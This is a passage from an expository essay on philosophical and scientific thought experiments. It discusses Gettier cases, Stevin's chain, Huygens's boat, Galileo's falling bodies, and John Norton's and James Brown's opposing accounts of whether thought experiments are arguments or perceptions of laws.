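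### Discovering a theory and testing it

A thought experiment can also help someone come up with a theory, whether or not it supports the theory afterwards. Praëm and Steglich-Petersen, in *Philosophical Thought Experiments as Heuristics for Theory Discovery*, argue that philosophers have largely ignored this use. They admit that almost anything can help a person have an idea, including a hearty breakfast. They are interested in help that thought experiments provide with some regularity and that makes it unsurprising which theory the person arrived at. Breakfast may help regularly, but it gives no indication of which theory the person will arrive at.

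Their main examples are Gettier cases. Smith's true belief that someone in his office owns a Ford rests on the false belief that Jones owns one. Anyone who notices this will think of repairing the definition of knowledge by requiring a justified true belief that doesn't rest on anything false. This was the first new definition philosophers proposed in response to Gettier.

Keith Lehrer then imagined someone with equally good evidence that each of two colleagues, Mr Nogot and Mr Havit, owns a Ford, but only Havit does. She concludes from both beliefs that someone in the office owns a Ford. She knows this despite her false belief about Nogot, because her evidence about Havit is enough. So the new definition was too strict, and Lehrer's case suggests forbidding only falsehoods that are essential to the justification.

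Brian Skyrms showed that this definition was too lenient. In his example, a pyromaniac strikes a match of a brand that has always lit for him. This match is defective and would not have lit from friction, but a burst of radiation happens to light it. His belief that it would light was justified, true and not based on anything false, yet he didn't know it would. Philosophers then required that there be no fact that would destroy the believer's justification if he learned it, but they found counterexamples to that as well.

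Praëm and Steglich-Petersen think such cases help because it is easier to see what prevents knowledge in one example than to state the conditions for knowledge in general. A thinker can imagine the example without one of its features and check whether her judgement changes. But she can't tell from one example how general the repair should be, so she needs further examples. A definition designed to fit a case will fit it, so that case is not a real test.

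Some thought experiments don't suggest how to repair the theory they challenge. If Jackson is right about Mary, physicalism (the view that all facts are physical facts) is false, but her story gives little idea of what should replace it. Newton's thought experiment about the spheres does more to suggest a theory. Praëm and Steglich-Petersen set scientific cases aside, but the spheres seem to meet their standard, since it is unsurprising that someone who has imagined away every other body would think of space itself.

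A published thought experiment may not show how its author found the theory. Praëm and Steglich-Petersen believe that philosophers who offer constructive thought experiments have usually thought of the theory first. Their examples include Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid people there call "water" has a different chemical composition. Putnam used it to argue that what a word means depends partly on things outside the speaker. Whether he thought of the theory or the story first doesn't change how well the story supports the theory. But an author who invents a case with one explanation in mind may not look hard for others, so readers should look for them.

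Putnam probably devised Twin Earth to defend one theory, but it later helped other philosophers discover several more. They used it to ask new questions, such as whether mental states also depend on a person's surroundings.

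## Direct thought experiments: reaching a theory without starting from one

Direct thought experiments go from an agreed phenomenon to a new theory, as in Brown's standard example, Simon Stevin's chain.

### Stevin's chain

Two frictionless slopes meet at a ridge, like the sides of a roof, and one slope is twice as long as the other. A chain lies over the ridge and reaches the bottom of both slopes, with four links on the long slope and two on the short one. The long side carries more weight, but the short side is steeper, so it is hard to tell whether the chain will slide, or which way, just by picturing it.

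Stevin joined the two ends of the chain with more links, say eight, that hang freely below the slopes and make it a closed loop. Suppose the loop begins to slide towards the long slope. Once it has moved by one link, there are again four links on the long slope, two on the short one and eight below. Whatever set the loop moving is still there, so it would keep speeding up for ever with nothing driving it. We reject this, and so conclude that the loop stays still. Ernst Mach thought we reject it because of "instinctive knowledge", which is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a store of experience that we need never have put into words.

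The eight hanging links form a symmetrical curve, so they pull equally on both ends of the upper chain. Taking them away removes two equal pulls, which can't set the rest in motion. The four links on the long slope therefore balance the two on the short one.

The same reasoning works for slopes of any length. The weight of chain on each slope is proportional to the slope's length, so two weights on a cord over the ridge balance when

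*W*₁/*W*₂ = *L*₁/*L*₂,

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the weights and *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the lengths of their slopes. For example, 4 kg on a slope of 2 m balances 2 kg on a slope of 1 m.

Stevin only needs the claim that a loop at rest will not start moving by itself. This allows some endless motion, since without friction a loop that someone had pushed could keep circulating at a steady speed. Grundmann thinks we may not even need a general belief about perpetual motion, because we can recognise that this loop would stay at rest by imagining it. Either way, the law is as secure as the judgement that the loop would stay at rest.

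### Huygens's boat

The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens used an imaginary boat to work out what happens when two equal balls collide. The balls are perfectly elastic, meaning they lose no energy when they bounce. The boat moves past the bank at 5 m/s, and a man on board makes the balls meet head-on, each at 3 m/s relative to the boat. They rebound at the same speed. Someone on the bank sees the same collision but measures every velocity as 5 m/s greater in the boat's direction.

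| Velocity in m/s | Ball A before | Ball B before | Ball A after | Ball B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured on the boat | +3 | −3 | −3 | +3 |
| Measured from the bank | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

From the bank, the balls exchange velocities. The argument uses three assumptions:

1. Equal elastic balls that meet head-on at equal speeds rebound at those speeds.
2. Collisions follow the same rules on a steadily moving boat as on land.
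3. A ball's velocity relative to the bank is its velocity relative to the boat plus the boat's velocity.

Few people would dispute the first assumption, since nothing distinguishes one ball from the other. Yet the conclusion covers every head-on collision between equal elastic balls. If their velocities relative to the bank are *u* and *v*, they approach each other at equal speeds as seen from a boat moving at (*u* + *v*)/2. If one ball hits a stationary one at 6 m/s, the boat moves at 3 m/s. The first ball stops and the second leaves at 6 m/s, which is roughly what billiard players see.

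The third assumption is not quite true, because in special relativity velocities do not simply add. At these speeds the error is less than one part in 10¹⁵, and it does not affect the conclusion. Each velocity measured on the boat still corresponds to exactly one velocity measured from the bank, so balls that exchange velocities for one observer also exchange them for the other.

We can't work out from this argument how a heavy ball and a light one would rebound, because the first assumption doesn't determine it and moving the boat can't either.

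### Galileo's falling bodies

According to Galileo, Aristotle held that bodies falling through the same medium have speeds proportional to their weights, so that a stone ten times as heavy falls ten times as fast. Galileo attacked this view in his dialogue *Two New Sciences* (1638). His spokesman, Salviati, offers to refute Aristotle without further experiment, by "a short and conclusive argument" (translation from the University of Virginia's *Galileo on Aristotle and Acceleration*).

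Suppose Aristotle was right that objects fall at speeds proportional to their weight, so that a large stone falls at a speed of 8 and a stone of half its weight falls at 4. If the two are tied together, the slow stone should hold back the fast one, and the fast stone should pull the slow one along, so the pair should fall at a speed between 4 and 8. But the pair weighs one and a half times as much as the large stone, so by Aristotle's rule it should fall at 12, which contradicts the first result.

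Galileo had used this argument decades earlier in *De Motu*, a manuscript from about 1590. He supported the claim about joined bodies there with an everyday example, according to El Skaf's *The Function and Limit of Galileo's Falling Bodies Thought Experiment* (2018). A piece of wood falls through air faster than an inflated bladder, and if we tie them together, they fall more slowly than the wood alone and faster than the bladder alone.

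An Aristotelian could resist this argument. Grundmann points out that the claim about joined bodies is not part of Aristotle's theory, and asks why the Aristotelian shouldn't say that the pair falls faster than either stone. He adds that one stone plausibly slows the other if a flexible rope connects them, but then it is unclear whether they are a single body with a single weight. If they aren't, Aristotle's rule doesn't imply a speed of 12, and the contradiction disappears. Schrenk (2004), in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on Free Falling Bodies*, doubts that the argument proves Aristotle wrong or that it can establish Galileo's own law.

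These replies save Aristotle from contradiction, but their consequence is very hard to believe. If tying the stones together makes them one body that falls at 12, then a thread that weighs almost nothing speeds up both stones, and cutting it in mid-air should slow them down again.

Air resistance causes a different problem. El Skaf quotes David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg on two lead balls of different sizes falling through a medium. Each approaches a maximum speed, and if we tie the balls side by side, the pair's maximum lies between the two. But if we melt them into one ball, it falls faster than either did, because it has less surface for its weight. If resistance grows with the square of the speed, as it roughly does for a cannonball in air, melting two equal balls into one raises the maximum speed by about 12%. So in air, the claim that joined bodies fall at an intermediate speed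 can hold for tied balls and fail for melted ones.

Galileo knew that the larger of two balls lands slightly ahead, and Salviati admits a lead of two finger-breadths. By Aristotle's rule, a 100-pound ball that has fallen 100 cubits should be ninety-nine cubits ahead of a one-pound ball. Salviati tells Aristotle's defender not to hide those ninety-nine cubits behind the two fingers. The small lead can't rescue Aristotle's rule, but it does show that balls in air don't fall exactly alike.

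### From Aristotle's mistake to Galileo's law

Brown holds that once Aristotle's theory is rejected, it is "perfectly obvious" that all bodies fall at the same speed. We can check that step using Norton's reconstruction of the thought experiment as an argument, which is outlined below.

1. Suppose that speed of fall is proportional to weight.
2. Then if a large stone falls at 8, a stone of half the weight falls at 4.
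3. If we tie a slow stone to a fast one, the slow one holds back the fast one.
4. So the two stones tied together fall at less than 8.
5. The two stones together weigh more than the large stone.
6. So, by step 1, they fall at more than 8.
7. Steps 4 and 6 contradict each other, so speed is not proportional to weight.
8. Therefore all bodies fall alike.

Step 8 doesn't follow from step 7. If speed is not proportional to weight, it could still depend on something else. Brown himself gives the example of a world where red things fall faster than blue things. Tying two red things together doesn't make a redder thing, so Galileo's argument would not refute a theory that speed depends on colour. Brown concludes that Galileo's law is not a truth of logic. Anyone who infers the law from Aristotle's mistake is therefore using a further premise, which Norton identifies as the assumption that a body's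 speed depends only on its weight.

With that premise and two others, we can prove the law. Falling bodies speed up, so "speed" here means speed after a given time.

- **Weight alone.** The speed of a falling body depends on its weight and on nothing else. We can therefore write *v*(*w*) for the speed of any body of weight *w*.
- **Composites.** Two bodies joined together fall no faster than the faster one would alone and no slower than the slower one would alone.
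- **Continuity.** A small enough change in weight makes as small a change in speed as we like.

We also take it that the weight of two joined bodies is the sum of their weights.

Two bodies of weight *w* each fall at *v*(*w*), so by the premise about composites the pair can fall neither faster nor slower than *v*(*w*). The pair weighs 2*w*, so *v*(2*w*) = *v*(*w*). A third body of weight *w* falls at the same speed as the pair, so all three together fall at that speed too, and *v*(3*w*) = *v*(*w*). Adding more bodies in the same way gives *v*(*nw*) = *v*(*w*) for every whole number *n*.

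The next case is two weights in a whole-number ratio, such as 3 kg and 5 kg. These are three and five times 1 kg, so both fall as a 1 kg weight does. The same holds for any weights *mu* and *nu*, where *m* and *n* are whole numbers and *u* is a common unit.

Some pairs of weights, such as 1 kg and √2 kg, have no common unit. But weights of 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 kg and so on come as close to √2 kg as we like, and each is in a whole-number ratio to 1 kg, so they all fall as a 1 kg weight does. If the way a body falls varies continuously with its weight, then a √2 kg weight falls the same way too, and so all bodies fall alike. Without continuity there are mathematical exceptions, but they are too irregular for anyone to graph.

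The proof needs a weaker premise about composites than Galileo's refutation of Aristotle does. It only joins bodies that already fall at the same speed, so we could assume only that tying two such bodies together doesn't change their speed, without settling how a slow stone affects a fast one. Giambattista Benedetti had imagined a similar case in 1553, with two equal bricks that fall first separately and then attached. A determined Aristotelian could still reject the premise and claim that the bricks fall faster when attached.

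Another formal reconstruction, *Parts of Falling Objects* (2020), uses a theory of parts and wholes, and it too relies on a principle that Galileo didn't state.

### What supports "weight alone"

The proof's conclusion is that weight makes no difference to speed, so the premise that speed depends on weight alone matters only because it excludes everything else. It implies that two bodies of the same weight fall at the same speed whatever their shape or material, so a kilogram of feathers falls as fast as a kilogram of lead. This is already a large part of Galileo's law, and it is false in air.

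Norton illustrates the problem with a nugget of gold and a parachute made of thin gold leaf. If the two are attached, they fall at some intermediate speed. This is not a contradiction, because the pair is shaped differently from a solid nugget of the same weight and so need not fall at the same speed. Norton thinks the speed of fall depends on "weight alone" only in special cases, such as very heavy, compact objects in a very thin medium, and he calls Galileo's last step "a clumsy fudge".

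Galileo compared bodies of the same material instead of assuming a vacuum to exclude air. As El Skaf explains, the passage belongs to a debate about whether a vacuum is possible, and an Aristotelian who thought it impossible could have rejected a thought experiment that assumed one. Two lead balls of different sizes differ in weight, but in little else that could affect their fall. Using the same material makes the premise much safer but narrows the conclusion. El Skaf argues that even if we assume a vacuum, the thought experiment shows at most that all bodies of the same material fall alike.

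Galileo's career shows that this restriction matters. In 1590 he believed that a body falls at a speed proportional to its specific weight (its weight for a given volume) minus that of the medium. Gold would then fall faster than silver in a vacuum. He held this theory while also using the thought experiment that philosophers now credit with establishing that all bodies fall at the same speed.

The 1590 theory is consistent with the thought experiment. A cubic centimetre of gold weighs 19.3 grams and a cubic centimetre of silver weighs 10.5. Joined, they weigh 29.8 grams and fill two cubic centimetres, so their specific weight is 14.9, between the other two. The theory therefore predicts an intermediate speed for the pair, as the claim about composites requires.

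The theory that speed increases with weight leads to a contradiction because weight adds up when we join bodies. Brown calls such properties extensive, and observes that Galileo's argument works against any theory in which speed increases with an extensive property, such as volume. But colour, temperature and specific weight don't add up in this way, so the argument doesn't rule out theories based on them.

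Brown invites readers to try the argument on the "fifth force", a small correction to gravity that some physicists proposed in the 1980s. This force would make bodies fall at slightly different rates depending on their chemical composition. The argument seems to fail here, because joining aluminium to gold makes something partly aluminium and partly gold, which could fall at an intermediate rate. Physicists had to look for the fifth force with real experiments.

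Galileo also needed observations to reject his earlier theory. El Skaf describes two further arguments in *Two New Sciences*. In mercury, gold sinks while lead and the other metals float, but in air, a gold ball that falls 100 cubits lands less than four finger-breadths ahead of a copper one. The thinner the medium, the smaller the difference, so Galileo thought it "highly probable" that there would be none in a vacuum. El Skaf thinks the 1590 theory also fits this trend, since it too implies that differences shrink in thinner media. But its formula implies that gold should fall about twice as fast as copper even in a vacuum, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of less than four finger-breadths in air. The trend can't exclude a different theory on which a very small difference remains in a vacuum.

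Galileo's other argument compares a lump of lead with a bladder of the same size. Over a short fall the bladder stays fairly close, but over a longer fall the lead gets ahead by a larger fraction of the distance fallen. Their specific weights don't change on the way down, so Galileo inferred that specific weight can't explain why this fraction grows. Air resistance can, because it increases with speed.

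Galileo's thought experiment dealt only with weight. By the time he stated a law for all materials, he had reasons from observation to think that material makes no difference. He limited that law to a medium that, "on account of a vacuum or something else, offers no resistance" (quoted in *Other Propositions*, from IMSS, Florence's museum of the history of science).

### From one case to a law

Stevin imagined one chain and Galileo imagined one pair of stones, yet each drew a conclusion about every case of the same kind. In *The Laboratory of the Mind*, Brown explains this generalization as reasoning about natural kinds, classes such as gold or water whose members share an underlying nature. A chemist who finds that one pure sample of water consists of hydrogen and oxygen may conclude that all water does. She doesn't need to test a thousand samples, as she might if she wanted to know what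 proportion of swans are white.

She also doesn't conclude that all water is in a glass beaker, though her sample was. To generalise from one case, she has to know which kind it belongs to and which of its features the whole kind shares. In a thought experiment the author chooses the features, which makes it easy to generalise wrongly, as Norton thinks people did with Szilard's engine.

Stevin can safely generalize from one pair of slopes because his argument never uses their particular lengths. Anyone who doubts that the result holds for another pair can run the argument again with that pair. Huygens's argument works the same way, since we can choose a suitable velocity for the boat whatever the velocities of the two colliding bodies. Neither generalization relies merely on the judgement that what happened once will always happen.

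Galileo's leap is harder to justify in this way. We can repeat his argument with stones of any weight, but not with a lead ball and a wooden one, because "weight alone" is then in doubt. In terms of natural kinds, we have to decide whether the two stones are a sample of stones or of all falling bodies. We now have good evidence that falling bodies form a single kind in this respect. In 1971, for example, the astronaut David Scott dropped a hammer and a feather on the moon, and they landed together. But someone who only imagined the two stones would not have that evidence.

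### Platonic thought experiments

Brown counts Galileo's case among the few Platonic thought experiments, since he thinks it both refutes Aristotle's theory and directly establishes a new one. He calls them Platonic because he believes that in such cases the mind perceives a law of nature.

We can ask whether the class is distinctive without deciding whether the mind can do that. According to Grundmann, Rowbottom argued that whether a direct thought experiment is also Platonic depends only on historical accident. If Aristotle had never written about falling bodies, Galileo's thought experiment would have had nothing to refute, and it would have been direct but not Platonic. The proof above supports Rowbottom, since it doesn't mention Aristotle and would be just as strong if nobody had disagreed with its conclusion.

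Refuting the old theory can make the new one look better supported than it is. A reader who has just seen Aristotle's theory refuted may accept the only alternative presented, even though there was at least one other, Galileo's theory of 1590.

A thought experiment can also look Platonic and be wrong. Norton observes that some thought experiments that seemed to destroy the theory that the earth moves, and to establish that it is at rest, might well fit Brown's description. Ptolemy, for instance, argued that if the earth turned, clouds and thrown objects would fall behind it. His argument depends on the hidden, false premise that things in the air don't share the earth's motion. Brown can reply that he never claimed such thought experiments were infallible. But if they are fallible, classifying a thought experiment as Platonic doesn't tell us how much to trust it, and we still have to examine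 its premises.

### What a direct thought experiment entitles us to believe

A sound direct thought experiment entitles us to accept its theory, but only as far as every premise is secure, including the unstated ones. Norton defends a similar standard in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism*, where he holds that a thought experiment justifies its conclusion only as far as the argument reconstructed from it does, including its tacit assumptions.

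Suppose the theory follows from three premises, and a reader gives each a probability of 0.95. Each then has a 0.05 chance of being false. In the worst case these chances never overlap, so the probability that at least one premise is false is 0.15. The theory therefore has a probability of at least

1 − 0.05 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.85.

Now suppose she discovers that the argument also needs a fourth premise, to which she gives only 0.7. The guaranteed minimum falls to

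1 − 0.15 − 0.30 = 0.55.

The imagined scene has not changed, and she may find it as convincing as before. But the argument that seemed to justify believing the theory now guarantees it little more than an even chance of being true.

These figures are minimums. If the four premises are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.95³ × 0.7, or about 0.60. The theory might also be true even if one of the premises is false, and she may have other evidence for it, which she should count separately from the thought experiment.

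A reader of Galileo in 1638 might have been nearly certain that weights add up, confident about composites and continuity, and much less sure that shape and material make no difference. If she limits the conclusion to lead balls in a vacuum, the doubtful premise becomes much safer and the minimum rises again. She can choose between a narrow law she can hold with confidence and a general one that needs further evidence.

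Unstated premises are difficult to find, but one method is to invent a theory that is consistent with everything in the imagined case but not with the conclusion. A world where red things fall faster exposed the missing premise in Galileo's argument, and a finite space without an edge did the same for Lucretius's spear. Even an implausible theory shows that the stated premises don't imply the conclusion, as long as it is consistent with them. But the more plausible the theory is, the less confidence the missing premise deserves. A theory about colour barely lowers that confidence, while a theory about specific weight, which Galileo himself had believed, should have lowered it much more. Failing to find such a theory is weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because there may be one that nobody has thought of yet, as there was with Lucretius's spear.

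## Are the three kinds really different, or are all of them arguments?

A direct thought experiment supports its theory only as far as its premises are secure, so it looks like an ordinary argument. John Norton thinks every thought experiment in science is an ordinary argument, and he calls Brown's division into kinds arbitrary. If he is right, we need to ask whether the division still helps a reader decide what to believe.

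### Norton's case

Norton reasons roughly as follows.

1. Some thought experiments give us knowledge of the natural world.
2. Nobody observes anything new while doing one.
3. Apart from truths of logic, pure thought can't create knowledge. It can only transform what we already know.
4. The only way to transform knowledge so that the result is true, or probably true, is by argument.
5. So thought experiments give us knowledge of the world only by being arguments.

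The third premise expresses empiricism, the view that knowledge of the world comes from experience. Norton doesn't try to prove it, but he thinks it should be the default because most philosophers of science accept it. For the fourth premise, he says only that he knows of no other way.

In 1991 Norton argued that an argument must meet two conditions to be a thought experiment: it must suppose a hypothetical or counterfactual state of affairs, and it must mention particular details that don't matter to the general conclusion. For example, Galileo could have imagined a brick and a pebble instead of two stones and reached the same conclusion. Norton infers that we could replace any successful thought experiment with a plain argument for the same conclusion, though it might be harder to follow.

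One of his examples is a spinning disc that Einstein imagined in 1912, measured with short rods. Rods laid along a radius move at right angles to their length, so they don't shrink. Rods laid along the rim move lengthwise, so by special relativity they shrink and more of them fit. If the rim moves at 0.6 of the speed of light, each rod there shrinks to 0.8 of its length, and the measured circumference is π/0.8, or 1.25π, times the diameter. In Euclidean geometry it would be π times the diameter, so the geometry of the spinning disc is not Euclidean. Every step is a premise about geometry or relativity, or follows from earlier steps.

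Norton also makes the psychological claim that a person doing a thought experiment is carrying out an argument, often with some premises left out. His main reason is that we never seem to learn anything from thought experiments that we couldn't learn from arguments. Similarly, if a clairvoyant only ever told us things printed in our school yearbook, we would suspect that she had read it.

### Why trust would require a logic

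Other people imagined the same disc and got different answers. Joseph Petzold, in a letter to Einstein, treated it as a set of nested rings. Each ring shrinks along its circumference but not across its width, so he concluded that the circumference is less than π times the diameter. Vladimir Varićak imagined copying marks from the spinning disc onto a stationary sheet of tracing paper, and got a ratio of exactly π.

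At most one of these answers can be right, and Norton thinks that a good account of thought experiments must explain what went wrong in the others. If thought experiments are arguments, we can look for a false premise. Norton finds one in Petzold's version, which assumes that a rigid ring could be set spinning and stay rigid, when the contraction would shatter it.

Norton's second argument starts from such failures and, unlike his first, doesn't assume empiricism. Thought experiments can mislead us, yet we trust some of them, so the good ones must have a mark we can recognise. The mark must be in the text, since a reader can judge a thought experiment without knowing the author's reputation. But some details of the text can change without affecting the result, since Einstein's elevator could be made of wood, steel or brass. The mark must therefore be a structure that good thought experiments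 share, with slots for the details that can vary. Norton calls any system of such structures a logic, and concludes that we can rely on thought experiments only if they follow one.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because Norton's definition of a logic is so broad. A good structure also isn't enough, since an argument may be valid only because it includes a false premise, as with Lucretius's spear. Stuart (2016), in *Norton and the logic of thought experiments*, argues that by Norton's own empiricist standards, logical form never justifies a thought experiment in any deep sense. This objection is pressing because, in Norton's theory of induction, facts about its subject justify an inductive inference, not its form. We can generalise from one sample of water but not from one white swan, though the two inferences have the same form. So stating a thought experiment as an argument helps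 us find its premises, but we still need other evidence that they are true.

The philosopher Michael Bishop objects that one thought experiment can correspond to two arguments. Einstein imagined a box containing a clock as part of a challenge to quantum theory. Niels Bohr considered the same box but allowed for an effect of relativity on the clock, and got a different result. If a thought experiment is an argument, then the two men had different thought experiments and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, were talking past each other. Norton accepts that there were two thought experiments but notes that they were very similar. Either way, the results differed because Einstein and Bohr made different assumptions about space and time.

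### Brown's reply

In *The Laboratory of the Mind*, Brown grants that Norton's account fits destructive and mediative thought experiments. Both kinds start with a definite theory, from which a thinker can derive a contradiction or a consequence. He denies that it fits conjectural and direct thought experiments, which have no definite theory to argue from.

Norton holds that thought experiments are arguments, but he allows the arguments to be informal or inductive and to use premises from outside any fixed theory. Stevin had no theory of inclined planes, but he did assume that a loop of chain won't start moving by itself. We can even write out Newton's thought experiment about the spheres as an argument.

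1. The cord would be taut while the spheres kept their distance.
2. Something must explain this.
3. Rotation with respect to space itself explains it better than anything else does.
4. So absolute space probably exists.

The first and third premises are doubtful, but a weak argument is still an argument. Brown's reply therefore doesn't refute Norton.

Brown also points out that being able to rewrite a thought experiment as an argument doesn't show that it was one. By analogy, we judge which of two people is bigger by looking at their shapes. If someone showed that the bigger person always contains more molecules, we still wouldn't conclude that we had been counting molecules.

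He gives a picture proof as an example. Draw a staircase of unit squares, with one square in the first row, two in the second, and so on down to *n*. The picture makes it clear that

1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*²/2 + *n*/2.

Mathematicians usually prove this formula by induction, showing that it holds for 1 and that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next. Brown doesn't see induction in the picture, though about half the mathematicians in his audiences say they do. But the picture contains another argument. A diagonal line cuts off half of an *n* by *n* square, with area *n*²/2, and leaves *n* half-squares sticking out, with total area *n*/2. For four rows this gives 8 + 2 = 10. So even if Brown is right that nobody who looks at the picture is using induction, they may still be following an argument.

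His molecule example is more damaging to Norton's psychological claim. We can turn any thought experiment into a valid argument by adding the premise that if the phenomenon would occur, the theory is true. That Norton has managed to reconstruct every case he has tried as an argument is therefore weak evidence about how people think. The reconstructions still help a reader see which premises she would have to accept.

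### Darts and infinite numbers

Brown's most ambitious counterexample comes from the mathematician Christopher Freiling. There are more real numbers (all the points on a line) than whole numbers, although both are infinite. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no infinite size lies between these two. The standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute it.

If the continuum hypothesis is true, the real numbers between 0 and 1 can be put in an order, different from their usual one, in which each number has only a countable set of numbers before it. A countable set is one we could list using the whole numbers, and a random dart has zero chance of hitting a given countable set. Suppose two darts are thrown at the line independently. Ignoring the negligible chance that they hit the same number, one of the numbers they hit must come before the other in this order, and so belongs to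 the countable set before it. Every pair of throws therefore produces an event that seemed to have no chance of happening. Brown takes this to refute the hypothesis. Since no proof from the standard axioms could refute it, he concludes that the mind must perceive something that the argument doesn't contain.

Norton replies that the story about darts supplies extra premises that a proof could use. He also thinks the thought experiment fails. If we hold the first number fixed, the second almost certainly doesn't come before it, so the first comes before the second. We can't then treat the second as fixed and say that the first has no chance of coming before it. Brown expected the example to be controversial and reports that only a minority of mathematicians have accepted it.

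### Could the mind perceive laws of nature?

Brown's positive view starts from an account of what laws of nature are. A regularity can have no exceptions and still not be a law. For example, every book that is ever in Bob's office might be in English. Brown follows Michael Tooley, who holds that a law is a link between properties that makes anything with one property necessarily have another. On this view, the properties and the links between them exist outside space and time. The logician Kurt Gödel held that mathematical objects also exist outside space and time, and that we have something like a perception of them. Brown argues that if the mind can perceive some abstract things, perhaps it can perceive laws of nature too.

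Grundmann finds this inference doubtful. We can see some kinds of light, but it doesn't follow that we can see ultraviolet. Mathematical truths could not have been otherwise, whereas on Brown's view the laws of nature could have been. So to find out which laws hold in our world, we need information about our world that perceiving abstract things doesn't provide. Grundmann also asks why, if we can perceive laws, we know so few of them this way and physicists need so many real experiments.

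The other main objection is that we can't tell when such perception is reliable. Brown replies that people rightly trusted their eyes long before anyone understood how eyes work. But Norton points out that those people knew a lot about when sight fails. They knew that they saw worse in the dark and judged depth badly with one eye covered. We have no comparable knowledge about perceiving laws.

In *On Thought Experiments*, Norton (2004) gives an example of how such a perception could go wrong. Someone cuts a rod out of a metal plate, leaving a slot that it exactly fits. Far from any gravity, the rod floats towards the plate at an angle while staying parallel to the slot. As with the metre stick and the hole, the rod fits as measured from the plate but seems too long as measured from the rod. The contradiction disappears if motion never changes an object's length. The thought experiment therefore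 seems to destroy special relativity and establish a replacement, as Brown expects a Platonic thought experiment to do.

The mistake is to assume that the rod and the slot are parallel for both observers. If they are parallel as measured from the plate, relativity implies that they are at an angle to each other as measured from the rod, and this angle lets the longer rod pass through the shorter slot. We find the mistake by looking for a false premise. Someone who felt she had simply seen that lengths don't change would have no sign that she had misperceived.

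Galileo's career also counts against Brown, since he was already using the thought experiment about falling bodies when he believed that gold would fall faster than silver in a vacuum. If the thought experiment lets the mind see that all bodies fall alike, the person who devised it missed this for years. Brown can say that people sometimes look at a thing without seeing it, but then we need a way to tell when they have seen it.

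Even if people do perceive laws in this way, they may also do so outside Platonic cases. Norton asks how Brown can rule out that a glimpse of a law also helps people draw a mediative conclusion or think of a conjectural hypothesis.

### Imagination and mental models

Some philosophers think that imagination does more than argument can, but don't believe that we perceive laws. Tamar Szabó Gendler, for example, says of Galileo's stones that an argument can show an Aristotelian that his beliefs conflict, but leaves him several logically possible ways to resolve the conflict. When he imagines the stones and asks what he would expect to happen, he ignores most of these. Gendler suggests that he is drawing on what Mach called instinctive knowledge.

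Norton agrees that thought experiments can change how people think in this way, but says that arguments can too. Mathematicians once assumed that any property defines a set. Bertrand Russell asked whether the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself. If it is, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. This argument made mathematicians give up the assumption. Norton adds that imagination often leads us to give up the wrong belief. In the example of the rod and the slot, it leads us to blame relativity.

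We can also imagine things that could never happen. Norton describes connecting an electric motor to a generator, feeding the generator's current back into the motor, and reading a surplus of power on a shiny brass meter. We can picture this in as much detail as we like, but it would violate the conservation of energy.

Nancy Nersessian and Nenad Miščević propose that people do thought experiments by building a mental model of a situation and manipulating it. If a fork is to the left of a plate and a knife is to the right of it, you can picture the three in a row and see that the fork is to the left of the knife, without consciously using a rule about "left of". Miščević thinks such models can explain our judgements about thought experiments without Platonic perception. He also asks how Brown's view accounts for the order in which we seem to judge, since we seem to conclude that this particular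 chain would stay still before we arrive at any law about chains.

Norton is open to mental models but thinks they support his view. We could put a cup, a saucer and a spoon in the same three places and draw the same conclusion, so the model has a structure that different objects can fill, which is all Norton means by a logic. This reply extends the word "argument" to cover a good deal of what his opponents call imagination, and much of the remaining disagreement is about how to use that word.

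There is still a practical difference, because a person can check stated premises but may not know what experience has built into her mental model. If she has only seen things fall through air, for example, she may imagine a fall in a vacuum incorrectly. We should treat whatever her model depends on as an unstated premise, even if she never thought of it as one.

### Where mediative ends and direct begins

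Brown concedes that the difference between direct and mediative thought experiments may be one of degree. He calls Huygens's boat direct but would reclassify it as mediative if its assumptions amount to a theory.

There is a good case that Huygens's assumptions about moving boats and adding velocities already amount to a theory. They make up much of what physicists now call Galilean relativity, which applies to far more than colliding balls. Yet Brown, discussing another thought experiment, describes Galilean relativity as common-sense assumptions about motion. Whether a reader sees common sense or a theory may depend on how much physics they know.

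The answer matters little because, as with the metre stick, the conclusion is at least as probable as the assumptions it follows from, whether or not we call them a theory. Calling a thought experiment "direct" means only that most people already accept its assumptions, so it can persuade more people.

The difference between inferring a theory and postulating one matters much more. We can be confident that the cord between Newton's spheres would be taut and still have little confidence in absolute space, because another theory might explain the tension.

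### Einstein's elevator

Einstein's elevator is harder to classify. A physicist is in a closed box far from any star or planet, and something pulls the box in the direction of its ceiling at a constant acceleration of 9.8 metres per second per second. She lets go of a lead ball and a wooden ball. The floor accelerates towards them and hits both at the same moment. To her, the balls seem to fall just as they would in an airless box standing on the earth.

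Einstein proposed that no experiment inside a small box can distinguish the two situations. This is the equivalence principle, and it covers light and clocks as well as falling balls. Suppose a ray of light enters the accelerating box through one wall and crosses to the other. The box speeds up while the light is crossing, so the ray's path inside the box is curved, and it hits the far wall slightly lower than it would if the box weren't accelerating. The same must happen in the box on the earth, by the equivalence principle, so gravity bends light. In a box three metres wide, the ray crosses in 10 billionths of a second and drops by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than the width of a proton.

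Brown classifies the elevator thought experiment as direct. But its conclusion about light relies on the equivalence principle, which looks like a background theory, and that would make it mediative. Norton describes the elevator as a way of arriving at the principle. We can resolve this by splitting the thought experiment in two and classifying each part.

The second part is mediative. It derives the bending of light from the principle, and someone who rejects the principle has no reason to accept the conclusion.

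The first part goes from the falling balls to the equivalence principle. Hardly anyone would dispute what the balls do, and no background theory implies the whole principle, so the two questions in our original table would classify this part as direct. But it is weaker than Stevin's argument. In a world where gravity pulled equally on all bodies but had no effect on light, the balls would behave the same way in both boxes, but light would curve only in the accelerating one. Before anyone had measured gravity's effect on light, a theory describing such a world fitted everything in the story about the balls. The principle was a bold generalisation that explained why gravity and acceleration look alike, and Einstein had to postulate it.

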